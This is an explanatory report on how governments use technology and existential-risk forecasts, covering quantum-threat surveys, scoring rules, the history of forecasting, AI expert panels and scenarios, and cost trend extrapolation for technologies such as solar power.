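# Forecasting Technology and Existential Risk for Policy Makers

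## What technology forecasts and existential risk forecasts try to tell a government

Governments use two kinds of forecast about things that are far off or without precedent, because officials have to make some decisions before the evidence is available. A technological forecast estimates what a technology will be able to do, at what cost, by what date, and how widely people will use it. An existential risk forecast gives a probability of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Governments took up technological forecasting in the 1930s. Existential risk forecasting grew out of academic philosophy after 2000, and its methods are still disputed.

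### A deadline for new codes

Governments face a decision of this kind about when to replace the encryption that protects their data. Much of that encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time but a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has built one that large, but replacing the encryption takes years, and an adversary can copy encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists.

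For the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023), experts estimated how likely it was that, within a given number of years, somebody would have a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048, a standard encryption scheme, in 24 hours. Wording of this kind supplies the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. Without them, a question such as "When will quantum computers become dangerous?" is too vague to answer or check.

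In the latest round, 26 experts put the chance at 28 to 49% within ten years and 51 to 70% within fifteen, according to Mosca and Piani (2025), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The experts' answers leave room for interpretation, so the two ends of each range are averages under a pessimistic and an optimistic reading, not margins of error. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) used the same method.

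Nobody can yet compare the ten-year figure with what happened, but it can be checked indirectly by looking at how the answers have changed and who ran the survey. The ten-year average was about 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023, which suggests steady revision rather than a sudden scare. Mosca and Piani, who ran the survey, work for evolutionQ, a company that sells quantum-safe security products, as the Global Risk Institute disclosed in the full 2024 report. The experts may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to want a second survey from someone who doesn't share it.

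On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. The earlier target was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). A forecast bears on these deadlines because a file that an agency sends in 2030 and must keep secret for ten years has to stay secure until 2040. According to the 2025 survey, the chance that a code-breaking machine exists by then is 51 to 70%. Under the 2035 target, agencies could have kept sending such files with the old key exchange for five more years. Whether the earlier deadline is worth the money also depends on the value of the secrets and the cost of the change, which the survey doesn't measure.

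Less than six months later, on 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption even faster, because several AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards to which the government is moving, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Anthropic said that the method breaks nothing in practice, and the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Still, a forecaster could have given accurate odds on the quantum computer and missed these discoveries, because the survey question covered only the risk that a new machine would break codes and left out new mathematics.

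### Terms and scores

The survey figure is a forecast in the strict sense, a checkable statement made in advance about a future event or quantity, usually with a probability or a range. A projection extends a trend under stated assumptions, which the person making it need not believe will hold. For example, the American sociologist William Ogburn expected average family income to double between 1950 and 2000, assuming that technology kept developing and barring catastrophes (Duncan 1959, *William Fielding Ogburn*). That figure means little without its assumptions. A scenario describes a possible future, often without a probability. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord 2014) includes a scenario in which rapid advances in AI give a single country a decisive strategic advantage. The paper calls this scenario extreme and gives it no probability.

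Ministers often need a conditional forecast, a forecast of one thing assuming that another happens. For the encryption order, it would be useful to compare the chance that a rival reads the files if agencies finish in 2030 with the chance if they finish in 2035. The difference, which the published survey does not include, is how much the earlier deadline would reduce the risk.

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and the reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes it. In an early example for timing, Ogburn's staff measured the average delays for 19 highly useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. It took 24 years to get from the first working model or patent to practical use, 14 more to reach commercial success, and 12 more to reach important use, about 50 years in all. The figures appear in *A Peek at Tomorrow's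 Inventions*, a 1937 newspaper feature. Much of the disagreement between forecasters begins with their choice of reference class. Someone who compares a new device with those 19 inventions starts from a delay of about 50 years and adjusts it, while someone who compares it with recent software starts from a far shorter delay.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone judge which days are more likely to be wet. Scoring rules reward both calibration and giving higher probabilities of rain to the days when it rains than to the days when it doesn't.

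The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic score uses the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, with a minus sign in front so that lower is again better. The same forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not.

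| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. The rules differ in how they score extreme confidence. A Brier score can never exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and a forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen receives an infinite penalty.

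### What each kind of forecast attempts

A technological forecast can cover capability, date, cost and spread, and a government may need any of these. For the quantum computer, capability means whether it can break RSA-2048, and spread means how many states or criminal groups have one. The survey covers capability and date. All four can eventually be scored against what happened, though the wait can be long. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy only weakly at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not improve it at all. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This last result should worry officials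 most, because they usually ask about effects.

An existential risk forecast concerns an outcome that can happen only once. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction this century and another gives 0.1%. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, in which case their Brier scores would be 0.01 and 0.000001. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second forecaster would score better whatever the true risk was. Anyone who wants to judge such a forecast therefore has to examine the reasoning behind it, or the forecaster's record on shorter-term, more ordinary questions.

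Writers often conflate extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe. Extinction means that no human beings are left. Existential catastrophe, as Beckstead and Ord define it, includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. From here on, a global catastrophe means an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. With just over eight billion people alive today, that would be more than 800 million deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1918 fell short of this threshold, killing tens of millions out of fewer than two billion people.

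A global catastrophe is not necessarily existential, since the survivors may rebuild. A catastrophe can also be existential without killing many people quickly, or at all, if it destroys the chance of recovery or of freedom. The word "permanent" is hard to use in resolution criteria because no observer can confirm, ten or a hundred years later, that a loss will last forever. Surveys therefore often ask about extinction or a death toll, and the answers do not translate directly into the probability of an existential catastrophe.

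### Why governments ask early

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. The obstacle is partly political, because groups form around a technology and acquire an interest in its continued use (*Social Control of Technological Risks*). Sometimes it is also physical. The NSA warned in December that some equipment agencies buy today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

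Collingridge doubted that forecasts could reveal a technology's harms while it was still easy to change, because he thought nobody could foresee its development in any detail. According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he advised decision makers to plan for being wrong by keeping several technical options alive, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few large, specialised ones. Advice on encryption has moved in the same direction. Otto reported that officials now treat operators' ability to swap one algorithm for another as no less important than the strength of the algorithm.

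Flexibility works well when a society can survive its mistakes and correct them. It helps much less with existential catastrophe, because a society may not survive its first mistake. Governments therefore have to rely more on forecasts of such events, even though nobody can score those forecasts.

### How the two fields began

Ogburn directed the US government's first large attempt to forecast technology, *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937). President Roosevelt took the 450,000-word report on a weekend cruise, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. The report named 13 inventions to watch, including television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and the mechanical cotton picker, and proposed a permanent board to keep watching. Ogburn believed that laws and institutions adapt to new technology after a delay, which he called cultural lag, and that this delay caused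 most social problems. He also thought that trends rarely change suddenly, because many causes drive them together. That makes them easier to foresee but harder to redirect, so he wanted forecasts mainly to help institutions adjust in time.

Some entries on the list anticipated real changes. The staff asked whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus farm labour to northern and western cities. Machines took over the harvest after the Second World War, and millions of Black southerners moved, though segregation and better wages elsewhere were also reasons. Other entries, such as "tray agriculture" and petrol made from coal, stayed marginal in the United States.

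The armed forces followed in September 1944, when General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, asked the aeronautics researcher Theodore von Kármán to report on the future of air power. According to *Toward New Horizons* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Arnold wanted him to think twenty years ahead and was in no hurry for the result. Von Kármán chose 33 academic colleagues, and after a year's study in the United States, Europe and Asia they produced fourteen volumes. *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn, 1988), the Air Force's own history of its forecasting, credits the work with two lasting changes, the creation of a Scientific Advisory Board in 1947 and of a separate research and development command in 1950. The Air Force repeated the exercise about every ten years until 1986. Gorn found that each time it relied less on independent scientists and more on its own staff, so it came to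 write the forecasts about programmes it had an interest in defending.

RAND, a research organisation that grew out of Air Force work, turned forecasting into a method. Its best-known exercise, in 1964, used the Delphi method, which gathers expert opinion through repeated questionnaires. Bauman looks back on a very mixed record in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* The panel expected the world population to reach eight billion in 2100, about 80 years too late. One member predicted control over gravity, and RAND's researchers wrote that they were surprised the other experts had not challenged it.

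Congress was closer to Ogburn in wanting to know the effects of technology. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment to supply "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet*, the office had about 200 staff and a $22 million budget by 1995, and produced nearly 750 assessments and other publications over its life. Congress then stopped funding it as part of a pledge to shrink congressional staff, but the law that created the office is still in force.

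The study of existential risk has a shorter history, partly because the idea took a long time to form. Aristotle supposed that people had already made every discovery many times over. Urbanomic's *Future Trajectories* points out that they would then have met every danger too. This reasoning overlooks extinction, because nobody survives it to report it. Nuclear weapons made extinction a concrete possibility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, which grouped extinction with other permanent losses of potential. He directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded in 2012.

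*Global existential risks* (2023), a report by the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, described growing scepticism about existential risk research, its philosophical foundations and some of its supporters' motives. Critics argued that most of the familiar risks, except large-scale nuclear war, are too improbable or too distant to deserve much money. The unit concluded that the main question for policy makers is how to divide limited attention among threats that differ in likelihood and timing.

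AI is a subject of both technology and existential risk forecasts, and an early survey asked for both. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 100 most-cited AI researchers. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a technology forecast. They also asked how good or bad the consequences would be for humanity, with existential catastrophe as the worst option. The median estimates were a 10% chance of such a machine by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, and the respondents gave the worst outcome an 8% chance.

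Beckstead and Ord presented these results to the British government in 2014, in a chapter for its chief scientific adviser's annual report, and warned against taking them at face value. Only 29 researchers had replied. They were experts in building AI systems, not in predicting how those systems would affect society, and past predictions about AI had a mixed record. A panel of about 20 leading researchers had met in 2009 and was sceptical of any radical outcome, but it did not publish its reasons. Beckstead and Ord argued that this kind of disagreement made it impossible to rule the danger out, and that governments should include long-term risks from AI when they scan for future threats.

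## Choosing the question and the form of the answer

An official who takes that advice still has to decide what to ask. "Will AI become dangerous?" is a sensible worry, but it is as vague as the earlier question about dangerous quantum computers. Nobody can settle it until it specifies an event, a threshold that separates that event from lesser ones, a date, and a source of truth, meaning the person, document or statistic used to decide the answer.

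### Redrafting a vague question

The question "Will AI cause a disaster?" specifies an event but no date, so the only possible answers are "yes" and "not yet". Adding "by the end of 2050" fixes that but doesn't specify how large the disaster must be. If one forecaster is thinking of a train crash and another of a war, they will give different probabilities even if they agree about what AI is likely to do.

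The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a threshold based on deaths or damage. The Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and other forecasters. In May and June 2026, it asked them for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it caused that much damage. The median expert said 62%.

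"AI-driven" is still open to dispute. If hackers used a chatbot to write part of the code that shut down a power station in winter, and 80 people died of cold, some would blame the AI and others would say the hackers could have managed without it. A careful drafter decides such cases in advance and says who will rule on the rest. A fuller version might read: "Before the end of 2050, will an official inquiry find that a single event killed at least 50 people, or caused at least $100 billion in damage at 2026 prices, and would not have happened without the output or action of an AI system?" This version is clumsier, and a government could keep the answer at "no" by never holding an inquiry.

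A published statistic avoids the need for a judge, but it may measure something slightly different from what the official cares about. LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gives a median forecast of $260 billion for global private investment in AI in 2030. Anyone will be able to look up the answer on the website Our World in Data. However, the series may leave out companies' internal research, data centres and chip manufacturing, so a finance ministry should not read the forecast as total spending on AI.

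Statistics also change after publication, so resolution criteria should specify which edition of a source counts. LEAP told its panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of American working hours, and the median expert expected 18% by 2030. A later version of the paper behind the 2% figure put the share between 1.6 and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecast is therefore a ninefold increase on the figure the panellists saw, but a little over fourfold on the revised midpoint.

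### What each form of answer is good for

Forecasters can answer in several forms, and the choice limits what an official can do with the result. A date helps with decisions about when to start. Assuming that the harmful event in LEAP's question does happen, experts gave even odds that it would come by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. A regulator that needs four years to set up a system for reporting accidents would learn more from the earlier date than from the median. But a date assumes that the event will happen, which not everyone believes. Multiplying by the 62% probability of the event gives a rough chance of 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5).

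Those last figures are probabilities for a fixed date, which is the form to use when deciding whether to pay for a precaution. If a measure costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss, it is worth its cost when the chance of the loss is above 10%.

For quantities, a range is more informative than a single number. The median expert's lower estimate was that AI would assist 9% of working hours in 2030, with a 75% chance that the share would be at least that high. A labour ministry could treat 9% as a level that AI use will probably exceed. But published ranges sometimes show disagreement between people rather than one person's uncertainty. When experts forecast the share of new American drug sales in 2040 that will come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter expected more than half and another quarter expected less than 10%. An official who sees "10 to 50%" needs to check which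 kind of range it is.

Conditional forecasts help with plans that depend on something still unknown. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. LEAP's median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The gap helps a police force judge how much its budget should depend on AI progress. It does not show how much crime a government would prevent by slowing AI down, because a world of rapid progress would probably differ in other ways, such as how much business people do online. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because only one of the conditions can come true.

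The condition can also be a test result. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) estimated how much AI progress would speed up and how society would change given each of several hypothetical results from tests of AI systems. A government with such forecasts can decide before a test which results would call for action.

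### The OECD's four scenarios

Officials can use a scenario to suppose a particular future and work out which of their plans would still work in it. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They reviewed evidence up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists, mostly in computer science and robotics, and revised the drafts after comments from an OECD expert group. They described AI's abilities using nine OECD indicators, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, each on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means human level. The best systems of late 2024 were at 2 or 3 on all nine.

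| Scenario | The most capable AI in 2030 | Indicator levels | Software task length | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does short tasks with detailed prompting and review by people | 2–3 | 4 hours | Airliner speeds, flat since about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Does well-defined tasks of hours or days, while people check important decisions | 2–4 | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" |
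| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer under broad direction | 3–4 | 24 days | The steady doubling of chip power |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks | 4–5 | Over a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

The task lengths are time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, in this case 50%. For software, Hobbs and colleagues started from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. If progress continues at that pace, the horizon doubles eight times in 56 months and reaches 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or about 24 days. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so the horizon doubles between four and five times in the same period. If progress accelerates, each doubling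 takes 10% less time, and the horizon passes one month. The calculation stops there because Hobbs and colleagues think the measure breaks down for longer tasks. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing.

The 24 days are 24-hour days, which come to about 585 hours of work. Someone on a 40-hour week would need nearly 15 weeks to work that long, so "progress continues" is a more dramatic scenario than it first appears.

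The dates are also sensitive to the assumed 10% acceleration, which Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. By their calculation, the most advanced scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 if it came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. They use the trend figures mainly to make the scenarios concrete, and relied more on the literature and the interviews. They also give arguments for and against each scenario, and add two variants to each in case abilities develop unevenly. In one variant of "progress continues", for example, AI remains poor at remembering and learning on the job.

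### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the four scenarios because they thought the evidence was too weak to rule any of them out. The experts they consulted disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions. The probabilities also would not necessarily add up to 100%, because the scenarios overlap and do not cover every possibility. For example, AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stall.

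The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also leaves out likelihoods, because it holds that more data or calculation cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. It recommends that officials stress-test a policy by checking it against each of the five scenarios and noting where it fails. A scheme to retrain office workers for other office jobs might work in the scenario where AI displaces workers only in certain sectors, but fail in the one where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If officials heard that the milder scenario had a 60% chance, they might never test the scheme against the other one.

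The way the office chose its scenarios is another reason not to infer probabilities from them. For the original set, which the 2026 version updates, it took five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, for 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Analysts cut these to 13 by removing the implausible ones, and experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. The experts could have passed over a likely scenario because it was too similar to another.

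One argument for attaching probabilities to scenarios is that they help departments decide how to spend limited money. A department that can afford to prepare for only two of four scenarios has to weigh them, and if forecasters don't supply probabilities, officials will use their own without writing them down. When the OECD's experts were asked what they expected by 2030, they described abilities that matched the "progress slows" and "progress continues" scenarios. Probabilities would have shown how strongly they favoured these two. Some scenario writers do provide them. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, for example, includes probability assessments with its projections for the next three years.

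Scenarios without probabilities can also go out of date without anyone having to admit a mistake. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that by February 2026 leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with 50% success. That was already three times the four hours that the OECD's paper, published the same month, gave for 2030 under "progress stalls". Progress could still stall at a higher level, and software is only one of the abilities the scenario covers. But if a forecaster had given a 20% chance that the task length would stay below four hours, that forecast could have been scored against METR's estimate.

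Not assigning probabilities to whole scenarios is reasonable, since the scenarios overlap, but not assigning them to the measurable parts is harder to defend. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the software time horizon will exceed two days by mid-2030, and the chance that it will exceed 24 days by then. Officials could still use the scenarios for stress-testing.

### A predicted share reported as a probability

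Even when a survey produces numbers, readers can misunderstand what they measure. LEAP's first survey gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" description, AI is a capable assistant, and in the "rapid" one, it outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The report, as published on 10 November 2025, put the average expert's probability at 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

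The survey had instead asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. Within days, a reader who had looked up the wording criticised the report on an online forum, first for omitting the words "best match". The words mattered because panellists had only three descriptions to choose from, so someone could pick "slow" while expecting even less progress than it described. The Institute agreed to correct the omission.

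Later that month the same reader raised the more serious objection that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain she will win. A second critic worked through the mathematics and raised the issue with the Institute, which had changed the text by 2 December. The corrected version says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

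The two readings can be far apart, because panellists can give the same answer even when their beliefs about the chance of rapid progress differ by a factor of four. Suppose one panellist believes the chance is 10%, and that 95% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it came and 15% would if it did not. The expected share is 0.10 × 95 + 0.90 × 15 = 23%. Another panellist believes the chance is 40%, but that only half the panel would choose "rapid" if it came and 5% would if it did not. The expected share is then 0.40 × 50 + 0.60 × 5, which is also 23%.

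Rewording the report could not fully repair the result, because at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did. The Institute's researchers pointed out, fairly, that this was one question among 18 and that their main findings did not depend on it. They chose the unusual wording because people in 2030 may disagree about which description fits, and a panel vote would settle the matter and allow scoring. It would have been better to ask two questions, one for the probability of rapid progress and one for a prediction of the vote. Copies of the report with its original wording still circulate, so anyone who finds the 23% figure should check which version it comes from.

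### A government restriction that did not count

In the 2026 survey that included the harm question, LEAP also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two AI models made by Anthropic.

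The Forecasting Research Institute explained that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models and the question was about restricting a release. The ruling was correct, because earlier forecasts lose their meaning if organisers change the criteria once they know what has happened. But a health minister outside the United States whose hospitals had started using one of these models would have lost access whether or not the event counted. Someone who saw only the headline forecast in July, a 50% chance by 2030, could easily have concluded that no government had yet stepped in.

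Some panellists expected a restriction to come late, arguing that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release. This reasoning fit the directive well. It was more useful to an official than the forecast dates, which covered only the part of government behaviour specified in the question.

One remedy is to divide the event into degrees. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* listed seven levels of restriction. Forecasters gave an 89% chance that the government would deny models to some entities, 10% that it would deny them to at least 100 countries, and 3% for the most severe level, a general ban with secret licences or no new ones. Only about a dozen people took part, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a single yes-or-no question about "restrictions" could have produced almost any of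 these answers, depending on how it defined the term. LEAP's question could have had separate parts for blocking a release, withdrawing a released model, and cutting off foreign users.

### Precise questions and relevant ones

The same difficulty affects forecasts of general AI, which loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do. Forecasters need a stricter definition, but the stricter it is, the less relevant it may be to policy. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the definition used on Metaculus as both too demanding and too lax. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so AI could take over most office work without meeting it. It leaves out long projects and new scientific insights, so a system could meet it and be unable to do most remote jobs. A finance ministry that planned for unemployment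 around the forecast date could therefore prepare too early or too late.

A broader definition is closer to what the ministry wants to know. In a comparison of how several AI researchers' forecasts have changed, FutureSearch counts general AI as having arrived when machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. But people can argue for years about whether machines can do "most" of this work, and FutureSearch admits that it is a stretch to say that some of the researchers use this definition.

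Judges can settle questions of this kind. For several questions in *Long list of AI questions*, including one about how much the world will spend on training AI between 2024 and 2040, the answer is the best estimate of a "resolution council". This works well for quantities that informed people can estimate but no official statistic records. A group of narrow questions is safer for a broad judgement such as whether AI has become dangerous, because forecasters would otherwise have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the events. LEAP's question about rapid progress went wrong in this way. An official worried about jobs could ask about the share of working hours that AI assists, employment in a few exposed occupations, and the number of new graduates that large firms hire. Each question covers only part of the worry, but a large change would probably show up in at least one of the answers.

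Before sending out a question, its author can test it by imagining a news story in which the criteria are met but the thing the official feared has not happened, and another in which it has happened but the criteria are not met. If either story is easy to imagine, the question needs another draft. It also helps to ask a few people to explain what they think the question means. LEAP had to leave a question about students' use of AI out of its analysis because too many respondents had misunderstood it.

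## Forecasting a technology from its past rate of improvement

The simplest way to forecast a technology is to assume that it will keep improving at its past pace, a method called trend extrapolation. The OECD scenarios do this for AI by assuming that the length of software tasks it can complete will double every seven months. Forecasters have tested the method most thoroughly on the costs of ordinary products such as chemicals, computer chips and solar panels.

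### From past prices to a forecast

A trend forecast takes four steps: choosing a measure, fitting a rate to past data, projecting that rate forward, and stating how wrong the result could be.

The choice of measure can change the forecast. For solar power, a ministry could track the price of panels per watt of capacity, the cost of a complete installation, or the cost of the electricity, which also depends on sunshine and interest rates. Panel prices have fallen faster than the other costs of an installation, so tracking them alone overstates how quickly solar electricity is getting cheaper.

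Forecasters usually fit the rate to the natural logarithm of inflation-adjusted cost, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a straight line. The fitted rate depends on the year the data start. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a solar module price of about $1,910 a watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The logarithm fell by an average of 0.136 a year over that period, so the price fell by nearly 13% a year. Since 1980 the logarithm has fallen by about 0.10 a year, or 9.5% in price. Projecting from 2013 to 2030 gives $0.08 a watt at the rate since 1956 and $0.15 at the rate since 1980.

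A forecaster also has to decide where the projection begins. One option is to extend the line that best fits all the data. Solar prices rose for a few years before 2009, so such a line put the next year's price well below the latest actual price. Farmer and Lafond instead started from the latest price and found that this gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

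### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. In the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. The cost after t years is today's cost multiplied by e^(μt), where μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost, which is negative if the technology is improving.

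Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed a different rule in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −b. If b is 0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32) = 0.80, a fall of 20%.

If Moore's law fully explained falling costs, a country could wait and buy the technology later at a lower price. If Wright's law holds, somebody has to buy the early, expensive units first, which is an argument for subsidies. Past data rarely show which law is right, because production of most improving technologies has grown at a steady percentage rate. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%. Cost then falls by 10.6% a year (√0.8 = 0.894), and both laws fit equally well.

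*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these laws and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Of the four other laws, one relied on annual production, which captures the advantage of large factories, one was Wright's law with a one-year delay, and two combined several factors.

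Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The law that used annual production did worse over short periods, and one of the combined laws did worse over long ones. The other combined law, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. That advantage may be hard to use because Wright's law gives the cost at a particular level of production, so anyone forecasting future costs must first predict how much the industry will produce.

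In the tests by Nagy and colleagues, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to forecast them.

### How wide the range should be

A single projected cost gives no idea of how far the truth could be from it. Farmer and Lafond filled this gap with a model called a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by the average trend μ plus a random shock, whose typical size is σ. The next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m years of past changes, the variance of the error in log cost is roughly

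σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the trend from limited data. A small error in the estimated yearly rate throws the forecast off further with each year projected, and a longer record makes that error smaller.

If a technology's log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year, or about 10%, over 20 years, with σ = 0.15, the median forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−1) = 37% of today's cost. The forecast variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.0225 × 15 = 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. The 95% range for the change in log cost is −1 ± 1.96 × 0.58, or −2.14 to 0.14, which converts to about 12% to 115% of today's cost. Despite its 20-year record of improvement, this technology has a 4% chance of costing more in ten years than it does now.

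Even this range is too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the previous six annual prices. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, probably because shocks tend to persist, so one unusually good year often follows another. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well, though beyond 11 years progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. With their full correction, the range in the example widens to about 8–169%, and the chance of no improvement rises to 10%.

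The same model can be used to compare two technologies. Suppose a rival energy source costs a third as much as solar modules did in 2013 and its price never changes. With the solar data and the correction, the chance that modules are cheaper reaches 50% after 11 years and about 78% after 20. A government planning a power station with a 40-year life can use these odds, whereas a single predicted date for modules becoming cheaper would suggest far more certainty than the data support.

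### Solar power since 2010

Official plans have often assumed that technologies will improve much more slowly than past trends suggest. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with the kind of model that informs international climate policy. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, while the projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%.

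| | Yearly fall | Cost in 2020 as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Upper limit of the projections | 6% | 54% |
| Long-run trend, roughly | 10% | 35% |
| What happened | 15% | 20% |

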